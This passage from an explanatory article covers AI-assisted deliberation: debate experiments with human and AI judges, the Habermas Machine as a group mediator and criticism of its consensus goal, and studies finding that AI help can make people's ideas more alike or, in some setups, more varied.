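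The results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the people did. When the researchers instructed half the AI judges to start from false beliefs, some models improved, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 50.3 to 60.1 percent. The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast it draws. The human judges, choosing between two statements, still did only moderately better than guessing.

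The human judges talked to one another after reading a debate, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent afterwards. They seem to have benefited from reading both sides rather than from the discussion.

### AI as a mediator

AI can also take part in exchanges between people. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It uses two language models, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). One drafts statements for the whole group from the participants' written opinions, and the other predicts how strongly people will endorse each draft. Participants then criticise a draft, and the system revises it.

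*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 5,734 UK residents rated an AI's statements as clearer, more informative and fairer than those of human mediators. More than 56 percent preferred the AI's version. The revised statements included criticisms from the minority instead of just repeating the majority's view.

This is evidence that AI can write a summary that people on different sides like, but not that those people reached a better judgment, since a statement can win broad support by being vague. Participants also exchanged views only through the system, so they couldn't directly question someone who disagreed.

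Some critics object to the goal of maximising agreement. The scholar Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the more modest aim of finding claims that people can accept for the purposes of a conversation without deeply believing them. A system with this aim could also identify exactly where a group disagrees and so set the agenda for its next discussion.

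This kind of mediator can handle more opinions than any human chair. But *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention is now the limit.

### Do people's ideas become more alike?

If many people consult the same few AI models, each person may produce better ideas, but the ideas may become more similar. That would reduce the cognitive diversity that makes exchange valuable. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found this pattern in an experiment published in 2024, in which about 300 people wrote very short stories. Readers rated the stories as more creative when the writers could get ideas from an AI model, and the less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI help were more similar to one another.

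Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reported a similar effect in 2025, after reanalysing brainstorming experiments in which some people had used ChatGPT. The same year, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues reported that AI writing suggestions narrowed the range of ideas in essays and made Indian participants' style more like that of Americans.

AI doesn't always make people's ideas more alike. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues had more than 800 people think of new uses for everyday objects after seeing a list of earlier ideas. When many of the listed ideas came from AI, people's own ideas were no more creative, but the whole collection became more varied. This may be because participants saw AI ideas alongside other people's and then had to think of their own, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for ideas can just adopt them.

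*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that debate among AI models produced better creative answers than voting did, but made answers from separate sessions more alike, even when the members were five different models. A modified form of debate kept nearly all of the gain in quality and produced more varied answers than voting did.
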